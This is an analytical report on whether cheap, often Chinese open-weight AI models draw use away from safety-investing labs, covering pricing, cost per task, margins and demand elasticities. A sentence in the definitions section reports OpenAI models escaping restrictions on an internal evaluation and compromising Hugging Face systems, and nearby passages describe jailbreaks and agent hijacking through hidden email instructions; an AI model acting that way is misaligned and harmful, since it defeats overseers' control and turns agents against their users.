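# Does price competition move AI use to developers with weaker safety practices?

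## What is claimed, and how AI models are bought and sold

Companies that build products on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can choose among several hundred models at very different prices. Many of the cheapest come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and the other American companies near the top of the price range are among those that do most to test their models for dangerous behaviour and block misuse. Some officials, researchers and executives therefore worry that price competition moves AI use towards developers that take fewer precautions.

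Lindy, a San Francisco start-up of about 25 people, sells an AI assistant that manages email and calendars. It first built the product largely on Anthropic's Claude models, and by 2026 Anthropic was its largest expense, ahead of payroll. In June its chief executive, Flo Crivello, announced that Lindy had moved all of its traffic to DeepSeek-V4. He described the model as ten times cheaper in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*.

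Škvorc's *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek* gives the company's engineering account, which is less sweeping. Lindy moved most of its traffic from Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini to DeepSeek v4 Flash, and costs on those routes fell by about 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet still runs when a user selects it or a harder task needs it. The engineers considered quality as well as price. They replayed real tasks through several candidate models, rejected one Chinese model (Kimi K2.5) that passed those tests but disappointed real users, and raised DeepSeek's share in steps while they watched whether customers stayed. Price still decided the choice. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek*, Crivello said he would switch back if Anthropic cut its prices.

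DeepSeek trained the model that Lindy uses, but a separate company, Atlas Cloud, runs it in the United States. This split between training and running a model complicates almost every question about price and safety.

### Who trains, who runs and who pays

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain with three kinds of seller. A developer trains the model. A host runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it. A router is a marketplace that sends a customer's requests to many models through one interface. One company can fill more than one of these roles. The best-known router, OpenRouter, takes 5.5 per cent when a customer buys credit. During 2025, the number of developers on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85, and the number of hosts rose from 27 to 90.

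Most of the new hosts serve open-weight models (often called open-source), whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the billions of numbers set when a model is trained. A closed model is available only through its developer or the developer's licensed partners; Anthropic, for instance, sells Claude directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The difference matters for price because a closed model's developer controls who may sell it, whereas any company with suitable computers can offer an open-weight model. Some open-weight models have more than 20 hosts, which compete on price and speed.

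Hosts charge by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word, and quote prices per million tokens. Text that the customer sends is relatively cheap because the model processes it in a single pass, and hosts steeply discount repeated input, such as a standing set of instructions. Text that the model writes costs more because the model produces it one token at a time, and the hidden working of a "reasoning" model costs most. The total bill also depends on how many tokens the model uses, and AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, use a great many.

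A customer can reach a model in four ways:

- through the developer's own app, such as ChatGPT;
- through the developer's API, an interface that lets the customer's software send requests and pay by the token;
- through a third-party host, as Lindy does;
- by self-hosting, which means running downloaded weights on computers that the user owns or rents.

Airbnb self-hosts customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash both told congressional investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

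How a customer gets a model determines who can see the requests, who can cut off an abusive customer and who collects the money. In the developer's app and API, the developer does all of this. When a third-party host runs the model, the host does, and a company that self-hosts oversees its own use. "Use of a Chinese model" can therefore mean sending data to a company in China or running a copy of the model on a rented server in Virginia. The host can also change how the model behaves, so a test result for "DeepSeek" may not hold for every copy of DeepSeek on sale. Škvorc found that the same model scored differently depending on who served it, and guessed that some hosts ran compressed versions to save money.

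Some use is also hidden because companies build their models on other developers' models. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the coding platform Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so a programmer who picked Composer 2 was using a model derived from a Chinese one, perhaps without knowing it.

All this makes "use" hard to count. Two common measures are a model's share of all tokens processed (token share) and its share of all money paid (spending share), and they can give opposite impressions. If a cheap model handles half of all tokens at a tenth of its rivals' price, its token share is 50 per cent but its spending share is about 9 per cent (5 cents of every 55 spent). Both measures can miss self-hosted use.

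### The claim as a chain

The claim is that low prices move AI use away from careful developers and that this makes people less safe. In full it has six links:

1. Models exist that cost much less than those of the safety-investing labs and do the same work acceptably.
2. Buyers respond to the difference in price.
3. The use that the cheap models gain comes from safety-investing labs.
4. The developers that gain it have weaker safety practice.
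5. Buyers do not correct for the weakness, by refusing to switch or by adding protections of their own.
6. Harm results, either through the use itself or through the revenue that safety-investing labs lose.

Economists measure the response to price with elasticities. A model's own-price elasticity is the percentage change in its use when its own price changes by one per cent. Cross-price elasticity is the percentage change in one model's use when another model's price changes by one per cent. Much of the public argument conflates the two. If DeepSeek halves its price and its use doubles, the extra tokens may be displaced use (work that Claude or Gemini did before) or new use (work that nobody would have paid for at the old price). Only displaced use reduces the business of labs that invest in safety, and measuring it requires cross-price elasticity.

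Safety practice means the evaluations, safeguards, monitoring, published policies and incident reporting that a developer or host uses to find and limit dangerous behaviour. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals, input and output filters, and account monitoring. One way they can fail is through a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should refuse. Another is agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, and the agent then acts against its user. An assistant with access to someone's inbox is an obvious target because anyone can send that person an email.

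In this report, a safety-investing lab is a developer that publishes a policy on severe risks, tests its models against that policy and maintains safeguards. A lab can meet this definition and still have safety failures. OpenAI meets it, but in July 2026 its models escaped the restrictions on an internal evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a widely used library of AI models, as Tom's Hardware reports in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

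Lindy's switch fits the first three links well. A cheaper model existed, the company moved because of price, and the work had previously gone to Anthropic and Google. The case supports the later links less. Škvorc writes in detail about the quality of the emails but doesn't mention resistance to jailbreaks or hijacking, though the engineers may have run tests that his short blog post leaves out. Any harm from drafting emails and booking meetings would more plausibly come from a hijacked inbox than from a user who wanted help with a weapon. Anthropic certainly lost revenue, though the amount was tiny by its standards.

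Harm can also occur without every link in the chain. Lost revenue could reduce a lab's safety work even if the developer that gained the customers were just as careful. Harm through use can occur without displacement, because a criminal whom Anthropic would have blocked takes no business from Anthropic by downloading an open-weight model. But price may have little to do with that case, since the criminal was attracted by the absence of a block.

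### Who argues for it and who disputes it

Few of the parties assert every step of the argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, describes the general mechanism, in which a developer that delays a release for extra testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. It also gives a reason why customers may not correct this. Many harms fall on third parties, and companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse or hard to trace.

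Among US officials, the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on China (2026) come closest to making the full claim. Their joint report of November 2026 compares Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which small and rural carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was affordable and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees also argue that anyone can strip the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. But much of their concern is about dependence on China, which would not apply to a cheap model from a careless American developer. The US government's AI testing centre, part of NIST, had earlier disputed even the premise that Chinese models are cheaper. Its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*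 (2025) reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in both security and cost.

The frontier labs, which build the most capable models, disagree among themselves. Anthropic has argued for the claim about weaker safeguards. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* contends that rivals who illicitly distil its models, by training their own on the outputs, end up with models that lack necessary safeguards. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects the conclusion some draw from this, that US businesses should be banned from using open-weight models. Setting out Anthropic's position in July 2026, he wrote that such models are very hard to guard or monitor and impossible to withdraw, but that a ban would do nothing about misuse, because the people who misuse AI are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable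 models, open or closed. On this view, the danger comes from releasing the weights, and Lindy's choice of supplier hardly affects it.

Advocates of open models go further and dispute that openness means weaker safety. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 270 signatories by August, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released. It argues that closed models can also be breached or misused, or fail without outsiders seeing it, while open models let many researchers find and fix weaknesses. OpenAI and Google signed the letter, but Anthropic did not. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, used his first post on X to promote the letter and oppose a ban on Chinese models, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

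Both sides have commercial interests. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopoly, told Tom's Hardware that many of the labs' safety concerns are sincere, but that cheaper rivals threaten the same companies just as they seek money from the public. The letter's signatories include companies that make their money hosting open-weight models and others, such as DoorDash, that save money by using them. Neither side's motives show whether safeguards differ between developers, but outsiders can test this.

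Economists mostly question the parts of the argument that concern buyers. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones of similar measured ability but still accounted for less than 30 per cent of tokens through 2025, which suggests that customers see differences that benchmarks don't measure. That evidence is now dated, since by July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly tokens, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at the spending-management company Ramp, told NPR that he expected American developers to respond with competitive prices or good open models of their own, in which case some of the use would return to them.

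*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines whether buyers correct for weak safety. In its mathematical model, one developer sells to several competing businesses, which lose reputation or face penalties when the AI misbehaves. Each business can reduce these losses by paying for additional safety training. Doing so also gives it an advantage over its rivals, so competition pushes the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profit. The developer may spend too little, because it receives only part of the benefit of its safety work. The model gives some reason to think that business customers would not ignore safety altogether. However, it covers everyday failures such as toxic replies or unqualified legal advice, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The main version also has only one developer, so customers cannot switch to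 a cheaper, less careful one.

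## How large the price gap is and where it comes from

The table shows what three developers charged per million tokens through their own APIs in September and October 2026. The prices for V4.1 Flash come from Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*. The rest come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's price list, and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*.

| Model | Weights | Input | Output |
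|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | closed | $10.00 | $50.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | $10.00 | $50.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | closed | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | closed | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (off-peak, early September) | open | $0.66 | $1.98 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (off-peak) | open | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna | closed | $0.10 | $0.50 |

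Opus 5.5 costs 33 times as much as V4.1 Flash for output and 27 times as much for input. It is also more capable. According to Tom's Hardware, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis scores Opus 5.5 at 58 on its Intelligence Index and the October version of V4.1 Flash at 45.

Open-weight models are usually cheaper than closed ones, but not always. OpenAI's closed Luna model is cheaper than V4.1 Flash. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens in August, according to *DeepSeek's revenue reaches 475 million yuan in seven months*, a Chinese-language article by Zhang Yaqi on the financial news site Wallstreetcn. That is 50% more than the price of Claude Sonnet 5.5.

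### Models of equal measured ability

The finding by Demirer and colleagues that open models cost about 90 per cent less tries to hold ability constant. They didn't pair each open model with a closed twin. Instead they ran a regression, which estimates how price varies with one characteristic while holding others fixed, on 152 observations from OpenRouter. In simplified form:

log(input price) = a + b × (Intelligence Index) + c × (open or closed) + other characteristics

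The Intelligence Index combined eight benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding, following instructions and handling long texts. The other characteristics were the length of text a model can take in, whether it supports reasoning, its age and its developer. The estimate of c was −2.00. Because the equation uses the logarithm of price, this means an open model costs about 0.135 (e⁻²) times as much as a comparable closed one, or 87 per cent less, which the paper's abstract rounds to 90 per cent. The estimate is fairly imprecise, and its standard error gives a 95 per cent range of about 67 to 95 per cent for the price difference.

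It also covers only input prices in December 2025. Fewer than half of the models on OpenRouter had an index score, though these handled 87 per cent of the tokens. At almost any given score, prices varied by up to a hundredfold, and the score explained only 10 per cent of the variation in price. This matters more to a buyer, because the average closed model may cost far more than the cheapest closed model that can do a particular job.

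### Cost per finished task

The price a customer pays also depends on the time of use, the length of the prompt and the size of the customer. DeepSeek doubles its prices on weekdays from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time, so an American office mostly pays the off-peak rate. OpenAI charges twice as much for input in its long-context tier, while Anthropic charges the same rate up to a million tokens on its recent models. Anthropic also negotiates discounts with large customers.

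Repeated input matters most for agents, which resend the same instructions and history at each step. Repeated input costs $0.20 per million tokens on Opus 5.5 and $0.003 on V4.1 Flash, a ratio of 67 to 1. The ratio for new input is 27 to 1, so list prices can understate the gap for agents.

More often they overstate it, because a cheap model may use more tokens or fail more often. A better measure is:

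cost per finished task = (price per token × tokens used per attempt) ÷ success rate

Dividing by the success rate accounts for retries. A model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time needs 1.67 attempts on average, if attempts are independent and someone notices each failure. The example below uses real output prices but invented token counts and success rates, and it omits input costs for simplicity.

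| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $10.00 | $0.60 |
| Tokens per attempt | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.20 | $0.036 |
| Success rate | 90% | 60% |
| Cost per finished task | $0.22 | $0.06 |

In this example, the 17 to 1 gap in list price shrinks to less than 4 to 1. Flash is still cheaper if finding failures costs nothing, but it fails an average of 0.67 times per finished task, compared with 0.11 for Sonnet. Sonnet becomes cheaper if each failure costs the customer more than about 29 cents, which a programmer paid $60 an hour earns in about 17 seconds.

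This favours cheap models where software can check the work, such as by running automated tests on a program, but counts against them where a person must read every answer. V4.1 Flash may be particularly poorly suited to work that a person must check. Tom's Hardware reports that it answered 43 per cent of questions correctly on a factual test run by Artificial Analysis, a good result for an open-weight model, but ranked near the bottom overall because it tends to give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

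Cost per task can also change while the list price stays the same. DeepSeek launched V4.1 Flash in September at 1 yuan per million input tokens and 4 yuan per million output tokens off-peak, according to TechNode (2026), and kept those rates when it updated the model in October. Yet the average cost of a task on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, fell from about 3.3 yuan to 1.3 yuan, according to United Daily News' *DeepSeek's new model is cheaper* (in Chinese). OpenAI similarly says it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries.

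In September 2025, NIST's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that one American model cost 35 per cent less per task on average than V3.1, DeepSeek's best, to perform at a similar level on 13 performance benchmarks. CAISI evaluated three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4).

That result and the 87 per cent gap that Demirer and colleagues measured about two months later can both be correct. CAISI showed that a buyer could find one American model that did the work for less, while Demirer and colleagues estimated the average difference in token prices between open and closed models. A buyer who pays for an expensive closed model can save a great deal by switching to DeepSeek, but might save as much by switching to a cheaper closed one.

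CAISI's figure is out of date because DeepSeek and its American rivals have since replaced the models it tested. Later comparisons mostly favour DeepSeek. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an August 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that an updated V4 Flash cost a fraction as much as closed models of comparable intelligence. DeepSeek says the October version of V4.1 Flash costs about $0.20 per coding task, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*. The model solved 77 per cent of the tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark, so if the $0.20 figure refers to that benchmark, each solved task cost about $0.26.

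Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describes this as far less than a tenth of the cost of comparable American models. The comparison favors DeepSeek, which ran the evaluations itself. The newspaper also compares the model's price with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, at $20 per million output tokens, and Claude Opus 5, at $25, although OpenAI already sold GPT-6 Sol for $10 and Anthropic sold Opus 5.5 for $20. DeepSeek's price advantage over the expensive American models is probably still large, but it is much less certain over the cheapest American model that can do the same job, especially with Luna on sale at 50 cents.

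### Why the cheap models are cheap

Competition between hosts explains part of the gap, since they serve the same weights, which most of them didn't pay to train. ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists 22 hosts offering DeepSeek V4 Pro in October 2026. Ionstream, one of the 22, charged $0.149 for input and $1.48 for output, less than DeepSeek's own listed off-peak prices in early September.

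Doubleword, a host that specialises in jobs that don't need immediate results, sells V4 Flash at $0.09 and $0.18, while DeepSeek's off-peak prices for the same version were $0.22 and $0.66. Prices also change quickly. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026) records the OpenRouter output price of V4.1 Flash falling from $0.60 to $0.20 on 24 November and returning to $0.60 two days later, perhaps because OpenRouter had switched the host whose price it displayed.

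Closed models rarely face this pressure. Demirer and colleagues found that the few companies allowed to resell a closed model charged almost exactly what its developer charged. Prices changed in 10.5 per cent of weekly observations for open models and 0.9 per cent for closed models, weighted by use. Faster hosts of open models charged more, so some of the spread between hosts reflects a difference in service.

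DeepSeek's models also need less computing for each token. V4.1 Flash is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its parameters into groups ("experts") and uses only a few groups for any one token. Tom's Hardware reports that it has 552 billion parameters, of which 16 billion (about 3 per cent) are active at a time. The computing needed for a token depends mainly on the number of active parameters.

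Memory is the other large cost. A model stores intermediate results from the text it has already processed, called the key-value cache, so it doesn't have to reprocess that text for each new word. V4.1 Flash's cache takes about 890 bytes per token and needs a quarter of the fast memory its predecessor's did. Using less memory per customer lets a chip serve more customers at once. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their main models, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the price difference comes from design.

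Another explanation is that Chinese developers accept lower profits or sell at a loss. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, is one way to test this. The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven-month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan, report says*, citing the technology publication The Information, reports that DeepSeek's API business had a gross margin of 82.9 per cent in the first seven months of 2026. It therefore spent about 17 cents in direct costs for each dollar of revenue. DeepSeek earned this margin before August, when it raised the output price of V4 Pro from $0.87 to $1.98 off-peak and $3.96 at peak, as Zhang reports.

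By comparison, OpenAI's gross margin was 39 per cent in the first quarter, and Anthropic expected its own to rise from 40 per cent in 2025 to 63 per cent in 2026. Those figures cover whole companies. DeepSeek's equivalent is 44.6 per cent, presumably lowered by its free chatbot, which costs money to run and earns little, so the margins are not very different. If Anthropic's costs stayed the same and it accepted DeepSeek's 44.6 per cent instead of 63, its prices would fall by about a third. With no margin, they would fall by 63 per cent, still short of the 87 per cent gap, so most of the gap must come from lower costs.

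The 82.9 per cent figure needs some caution. The Information's *DeepSeek's Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* cites two people with knowledge of the company's finances, and DeepSeek was seeking 50 billion yuan from investors at the time. The figure also depends on how the company divides its computing costs between serving customers and research.

An older disclosure suggests the same thing. In March 2025 DeepSeek put the cost of running its models at $87,072 a day, based on about 227 servers with eight chips each at $2 per chip per hour, as The Decoder reported. It calculated a theoretical profit of 545 per cent of cost, equivalent to a gross margin of about 84 per cent. That calculation assumed that DeepSeek charged the full price of its R1 model for every token, which it did not.

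These margins are evidence that DeepSeek doesn't sell tokens for less than they cost to produce. But investors, rather than customers, are paying for much of its research and expansion. DeepSeek lost about 715 million yuan on revenue of 475 million, and Zhang reports that it spent roughly 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in the same seven months. Hosts can sell DeepSeek's models without sharing those costs.

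DeepSeek does not belong to a cloud company, so its accounts are little evidence of whether parent companies subsidise prices. Alibaba, which also rents out computing power, could price a Qwen model below cost to attract customers to its data centres, and Google could do the same with Gemini. Such subsidies less easily explain low prices from independent hosts such as Doubleword, which have no obvious reason to subsidise DeepSeek. A young host may still spend investors' money to win its own customers.

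Distillation, which Anthropic accuses some rivals of doing illicitly, would mainly reduce the cost of developing a model. It could also reduce running costs by helping a small model do work that once needed a larger one. But distillation doesn't make a model of a given size cheaper to run, so it cannot by itself explain how a host can sell a million tokens for 18 cents.

### How much of the gap is the cost of safety

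A lab that invests in safety has two main kinds of safety costs. Classifiers, which are smaller models that check requests and answers for dangerous content, add to the cost of each request. Evaluations and safety research cost roughly the same no matter how many tokens the lab sells.

Anthropic's prices are indirect evidence of how classifiers affect price. Claude Mythos 5.1, which has limited availability, and Claude Fable 5.1 are both listed at $10 for input and $50 for output. Their predecessors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, also shared a price, although Fable 5 had additional classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, according to Finout, which sells cost-tracking software. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sent it to Opus 4.8 and charged that model's lower rate. Early data suggested that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

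Customers therefore paid no visible surcharge for the version with more safeguards. The safeguards may still cost Anthropic money. The company may spread that cost over all its products or set prices by what customers will pay. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge 10 per cent extra for some other forms of assurance, Anthropic for keeping processing in the United States and OpenAI for a service that meets a federal security standard.

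Gross margins help to limit how much of the price gap classifiers could explain. Suppose a closed model is priced at $10 and a comparable open one at $1.30, or 87 per cent less. At Anthropic's 2025 gross margin of 40 per cent, the direct cost of serving the closed model would be $6. Even if classifiers made up as much as a quarter of that, they would cost $1.50, about a sixth of the $8.70 gap.

Safety staff probably add less to the price at a large lab. A hypothetical safety budget of $1 billion a year would be about 2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its second-quarter rate, and about eight times DeepSeek's revenue at its average rate for the first seven months. A small developer would therefore find it much harder to match the largest labs' safety programmes, even if those programmes account for little of the difference in price.

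The regression by Demirer and colleagues gives this view some support. Their 87 per cent estimate controls for each developer's general price level, so it depends on developers that sell both open and closed models, as OpenAI has since 2025. Safety spending that a developer spreads evenly over all its models cannot explain a price gap between its open and closed ones. The support is limited because few developers sell both kinds, and safeguards that a developer runs only on its closed models could still explain the gap.

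Based on the rough figures above, a rule that made every developer and host pay for equivalent safeguards would leave most of the price gap in place. Settling the question would require comparing a lab's actual spending on classifiers and safety staff with its other costs, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's price list separates them.

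## How strongly buyers respond to price

In spring 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 per million input tokens and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3. Gemini also scored higher on the coding benchmark Aider, with 72.9 per cent against 60.4 per cent for Claude without its reasoning mode. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that Claude still had more use on OpenRouter.

It is also easy to overestimate how strongly buyers respond to price. When a cheap model gains use, it has often just become much better too, and the improvement may explain the gain. Comparing prices and use across models doesn't solve this, because good models tend to be both expensive and popular, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are.

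To isolate the effect of price, a researcher needs data on the same model sold at different prices while little else changes. Such cases are rare because closed models mostly keep their launch price. The three best sources of evidence all use data from OpenRouter, whose customers are disproportionately start-ups and app developers. These customers can switch models more easily than most companies, so they may also respond more to price.

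### Switching between hosts of the same model

Demirer and colleagues used day-to-day changes in what different hosts charge for the same open-weight model to estimate an equation that, in simplified form, is:

log(daily tokens) = β × log(input price) + speed, delay and context length + fixed effects

Because both tokens and price are in logarithms, β is the own-price elasticity. The fixed effects are separate constants for each model on each day and for each host of each model. The first set absorbs, for example, a burst of publicity for a new DeepSeek release, and the second absorbs a host's lasting reputation for reliability. β therefore mostly reflects how token use responds when one host changes its price relative to other hosts of the same model.

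The preferred estimate of β, from 32,539 observations, is −1.11, and its standard error gives a 95 per cent range of roughly −0.7 to −1.5. Controlling only for the date gave an estimate of −0.55. Adding a constant for each model moved it to −1.08, because differences in quality had hidden about half of the response.

An elasticity of −1.11 means a host that cuts its price by 10 per cent gets about 12 per cent more tokens. That is a weak response, given that the hosts sell the same model weights. Hosts differ in speed, uptime and data policies, and some customers probably never check prices again after choosing a host. OpenRouter's software also picks a host, partly by price, for customers who don't name one, so some of the measured response comes from the software rather than from buyers.

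The estimate is weak evidence about movement between developers. If Doubleword wins a V4 Flash customer from DeepSeek by charging less, the customer still uses DeepSeek's model. The monitoring around the model may change, but Anthropic hasn't lost a customer.

Some of the use that a host gains by cutting its price comes from other hosts, so the response of total AI use to a general fall in prices must also be weaker than −1.11. Demirer and colleagues therefore doubt that AI shows a short-run Jevons paradox, in which total spending on a resource rises when it becomes cheaper to use. They say the response could be larger over several years, as companies find new uses for AI. They call the estimates preliminary, and the abstract of the paper's later version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* doesn't mention them.

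### Switching between open and closed models

The most direct evidence on whether open models take use from closed ones is a New York University student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026). It uses 27 weeks of data, from 24 August 2025 to 22 February 2026, covering 53 models and about 154 trillion tokens.

Prices of individual models barely changed in that time, so only 0.02 per cent of the variation in price came from a model's own price changing. The rest came from differences between models. Lisk therefore grouped the models into 20 products by developer and tier (flagship, balanced or value), such as Google's value models. A product's average price changes when a new model joins the group or customers switch between models in it. Grouping raised the useful share of the variation, which comes from a product's own price changing, to 23 per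 cent.

Lisk then estimated a nested-logit model, a standard tool for studying demand for competing products. In an ordinary logit model, buyers who leave one product spread themselves over the others in proportion to their market shares. A nested logit sorts the products into groups, called nests, and lets buyers prefer another product from the same nest. Lisk used two nests, open and closed. The equation for each product in each week is:

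ln(s) − ln(s₀) = α ln(p) + σ ln(w) + βX + δ + ξ

- s is the product's share of the whole market, and s₀ is the share of the "outside option", meaning everything other than the 20 products.
- p is the product's average price, weighted by tokens.
- w is the product's share of its own nest.
- X stands for a quality score based on human votes, whether the product is open, and whether it is the newest in its series.
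- δ absorbs anything that affected all products that week, and ξ is the unexplained remainder.

The coefficient α measures how sensitive buyers are to price, and σ measures how closely products in the same nest compete. The nests make no difference when σ is 0, and buyers almost never switch to a product in another nest when it is near 1. Price and nest share both depend partly on demand, so an ordinary regression would not separate cause from effect. Lisk therefore predicted both from the number and quality of other products on the platform, assuming that these affect a product's use only through its price and nest share.

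The estimate of α was −0.211 and that of σ was 0.78, with 95 per cent ranges of −0.28 to −0.14 and 0.69 to 0.87. In a nested logit of this form, the elasticities follow from these two numbers and the market shares:

own-price elasticity = α × [1 − σw − (1 − σ)s] ÷ (1 − σ)

cross-price elasticity, same nest = −α × [σw′ ÷ (1 − σ) + s′]

cross-price elasticity, other nest = −α × s′

Here w′ and s′ are the shares of the product whose price changes. The own-price elasticity averaged −0.78, so a 10 per cent price cut would raise a product's use by almost 9 per cent and slightly reduce its revenue. Among the ten largest products, the cross-price elasticity averaged 0.126 within a nest and 0.008 between nests, a ratio of about 15.

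If DeepSeek cut the price of its main product by 10 per cent, these averages imply that another open product would lose about 1.3 per cent of its use and a closed one less than 0.1 per cent. The ratio of 15 exaggerates the difference in tokens, because closed models had nearly four-fifths of the tokens in the sample. Lisk's coefficients imply that if an open product with a quarter of all open-model use cut its price, about 75 of every 100 tokens it gained would come from other open models, 11 from closed models and 14 from the outside option.

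This counts against the claim that low prices shift use away from labs that invest in safety. The same coefficients imply that if every open model halved its price, closed models would lose less than 2 per cent of their use. Even if open models started with half of OpenRouter's tokens, closed models would lose only about 4 per cent.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed size of the outside option, which nobody observes. Lisk set it at half of the market. If it is one-third, the own-price elasticity is −1.10. If it is two-thirds, σ rises above 1 and the model gives nonsensical results, such as a positive own-price elasticity. The ratio between the cross-price elasticities varies less near the baseline, but it jumps to 52 with an outside share of 60 per cent. The outside option also includes Claude bought directly from Anthropic, so some of the 14 tokens in the example could be displaced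 use.

The formula for products in the other nest depends only on the share of the product whose price changed. It therefore implies that a DeepSeek price cut takes the same percentage from Claude Opus as from Google's much cheaper Flash models, though DeepSeek probably competes more with Flash. It is also doubtful that the predictors of price affect demand only through price, as the method assumes, because a strong new rival can take customers even if prices don't change.

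The data also end in February 2026, before most of the later growth of Chinese models on OpenRouter. Lindy switched from Claude to DeepSeek, a kind of switch that is rare according to the estimates but has probably become more common as open models have improved.

Some later evidence suggests that open models still compete most closely with each other. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares share prices in the days after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Zhipu, the Chinese developer of what had been the best open-weight model, lost 35 per cent of its value, and MiniMax, another Chinese open-model developer, lost 17 per cent. Futures tied to OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5 and 2 per cent. The comparison is rough because the futures trade thinly on cryptocurrency exchanges, and a war and an earnings season were moving markets at the same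 time. Prices also reflect what investors expected, which may differ from what customers did.

### A 90 per cent discount

OpenAI's price changes in summer 2026 were closer to an experiment. The company launched three GPT-5.6 models on 9 July: Sol, the largest, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenRouter customers could buy Terra and Luna at half price. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its list prices by 20 per cent for Terra and 80 per cent for Luna. Together, the two reductions made Terra 60 per cent cheaper and Luna 90 per cent cheaper than at launch.

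The effect of a price cut is hard to measure if the company made it in response to weak demand. OpenAI attributed the new list prices to efficiency and, according to Willison (2026), said it had used Sol to speed up the software that serves the models. But Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put OpenAI under pressure to justify its prices, and that such cuts usually come months after a launch, while this one came after three weeks.

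OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use during the 19-day discount with average daily use from 8 to 26 July. The first two rows below come from that post, and the last two follow from them.

| | Luna | Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Price cut from 30 July | 90% | 60% |
| Daily tokens, relative to before | 13.8 times | 5.6 times |
| Implied elasticity | −1.14 | −1.88 |
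| Implied spending, relative to before | 1.38 times | 2.24 times |

For changes this large, the elasticity is the logarithm of the change in use divided by the logarithm of the change in price. For Luna, that is ln(13.8) ÷ ln(0.1), or −1.14. Customers spent about 38 per cent more on Luna (13.8 × 0.1 = 1.38), even though each token cost a tenth as much.

The first estimate for Luna needs two corrections, which move it in opposite directions. In the first three days, Luna was only 50 per cent cheaper. If customers had used it evenly throughout, its average price would have been 84 per cent lower and the elasticity about −1.45. Luna would also have grown somewhat without the discount. Sol, which launched on the same day and had no discount until 17 August, grew by 11 per cent. Allowing for that much growth moves the first estimate closer to zero, to −1.09.

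Other problems are harder to correct, and they probably make the response look stronger than the response to a permanent price cut on a familiar model. Before the discount, Luna and Terra together had just 0.7 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens, and use can multiply more easily from such a low level than it can for an established model. Many customers may have been trying an 18-day-old model for the first time. The half-price offer also gave anyone who bought these models directly from OpenAI a reason to switch to OpenRouter, which would look like new demand in OpenRouter's data.

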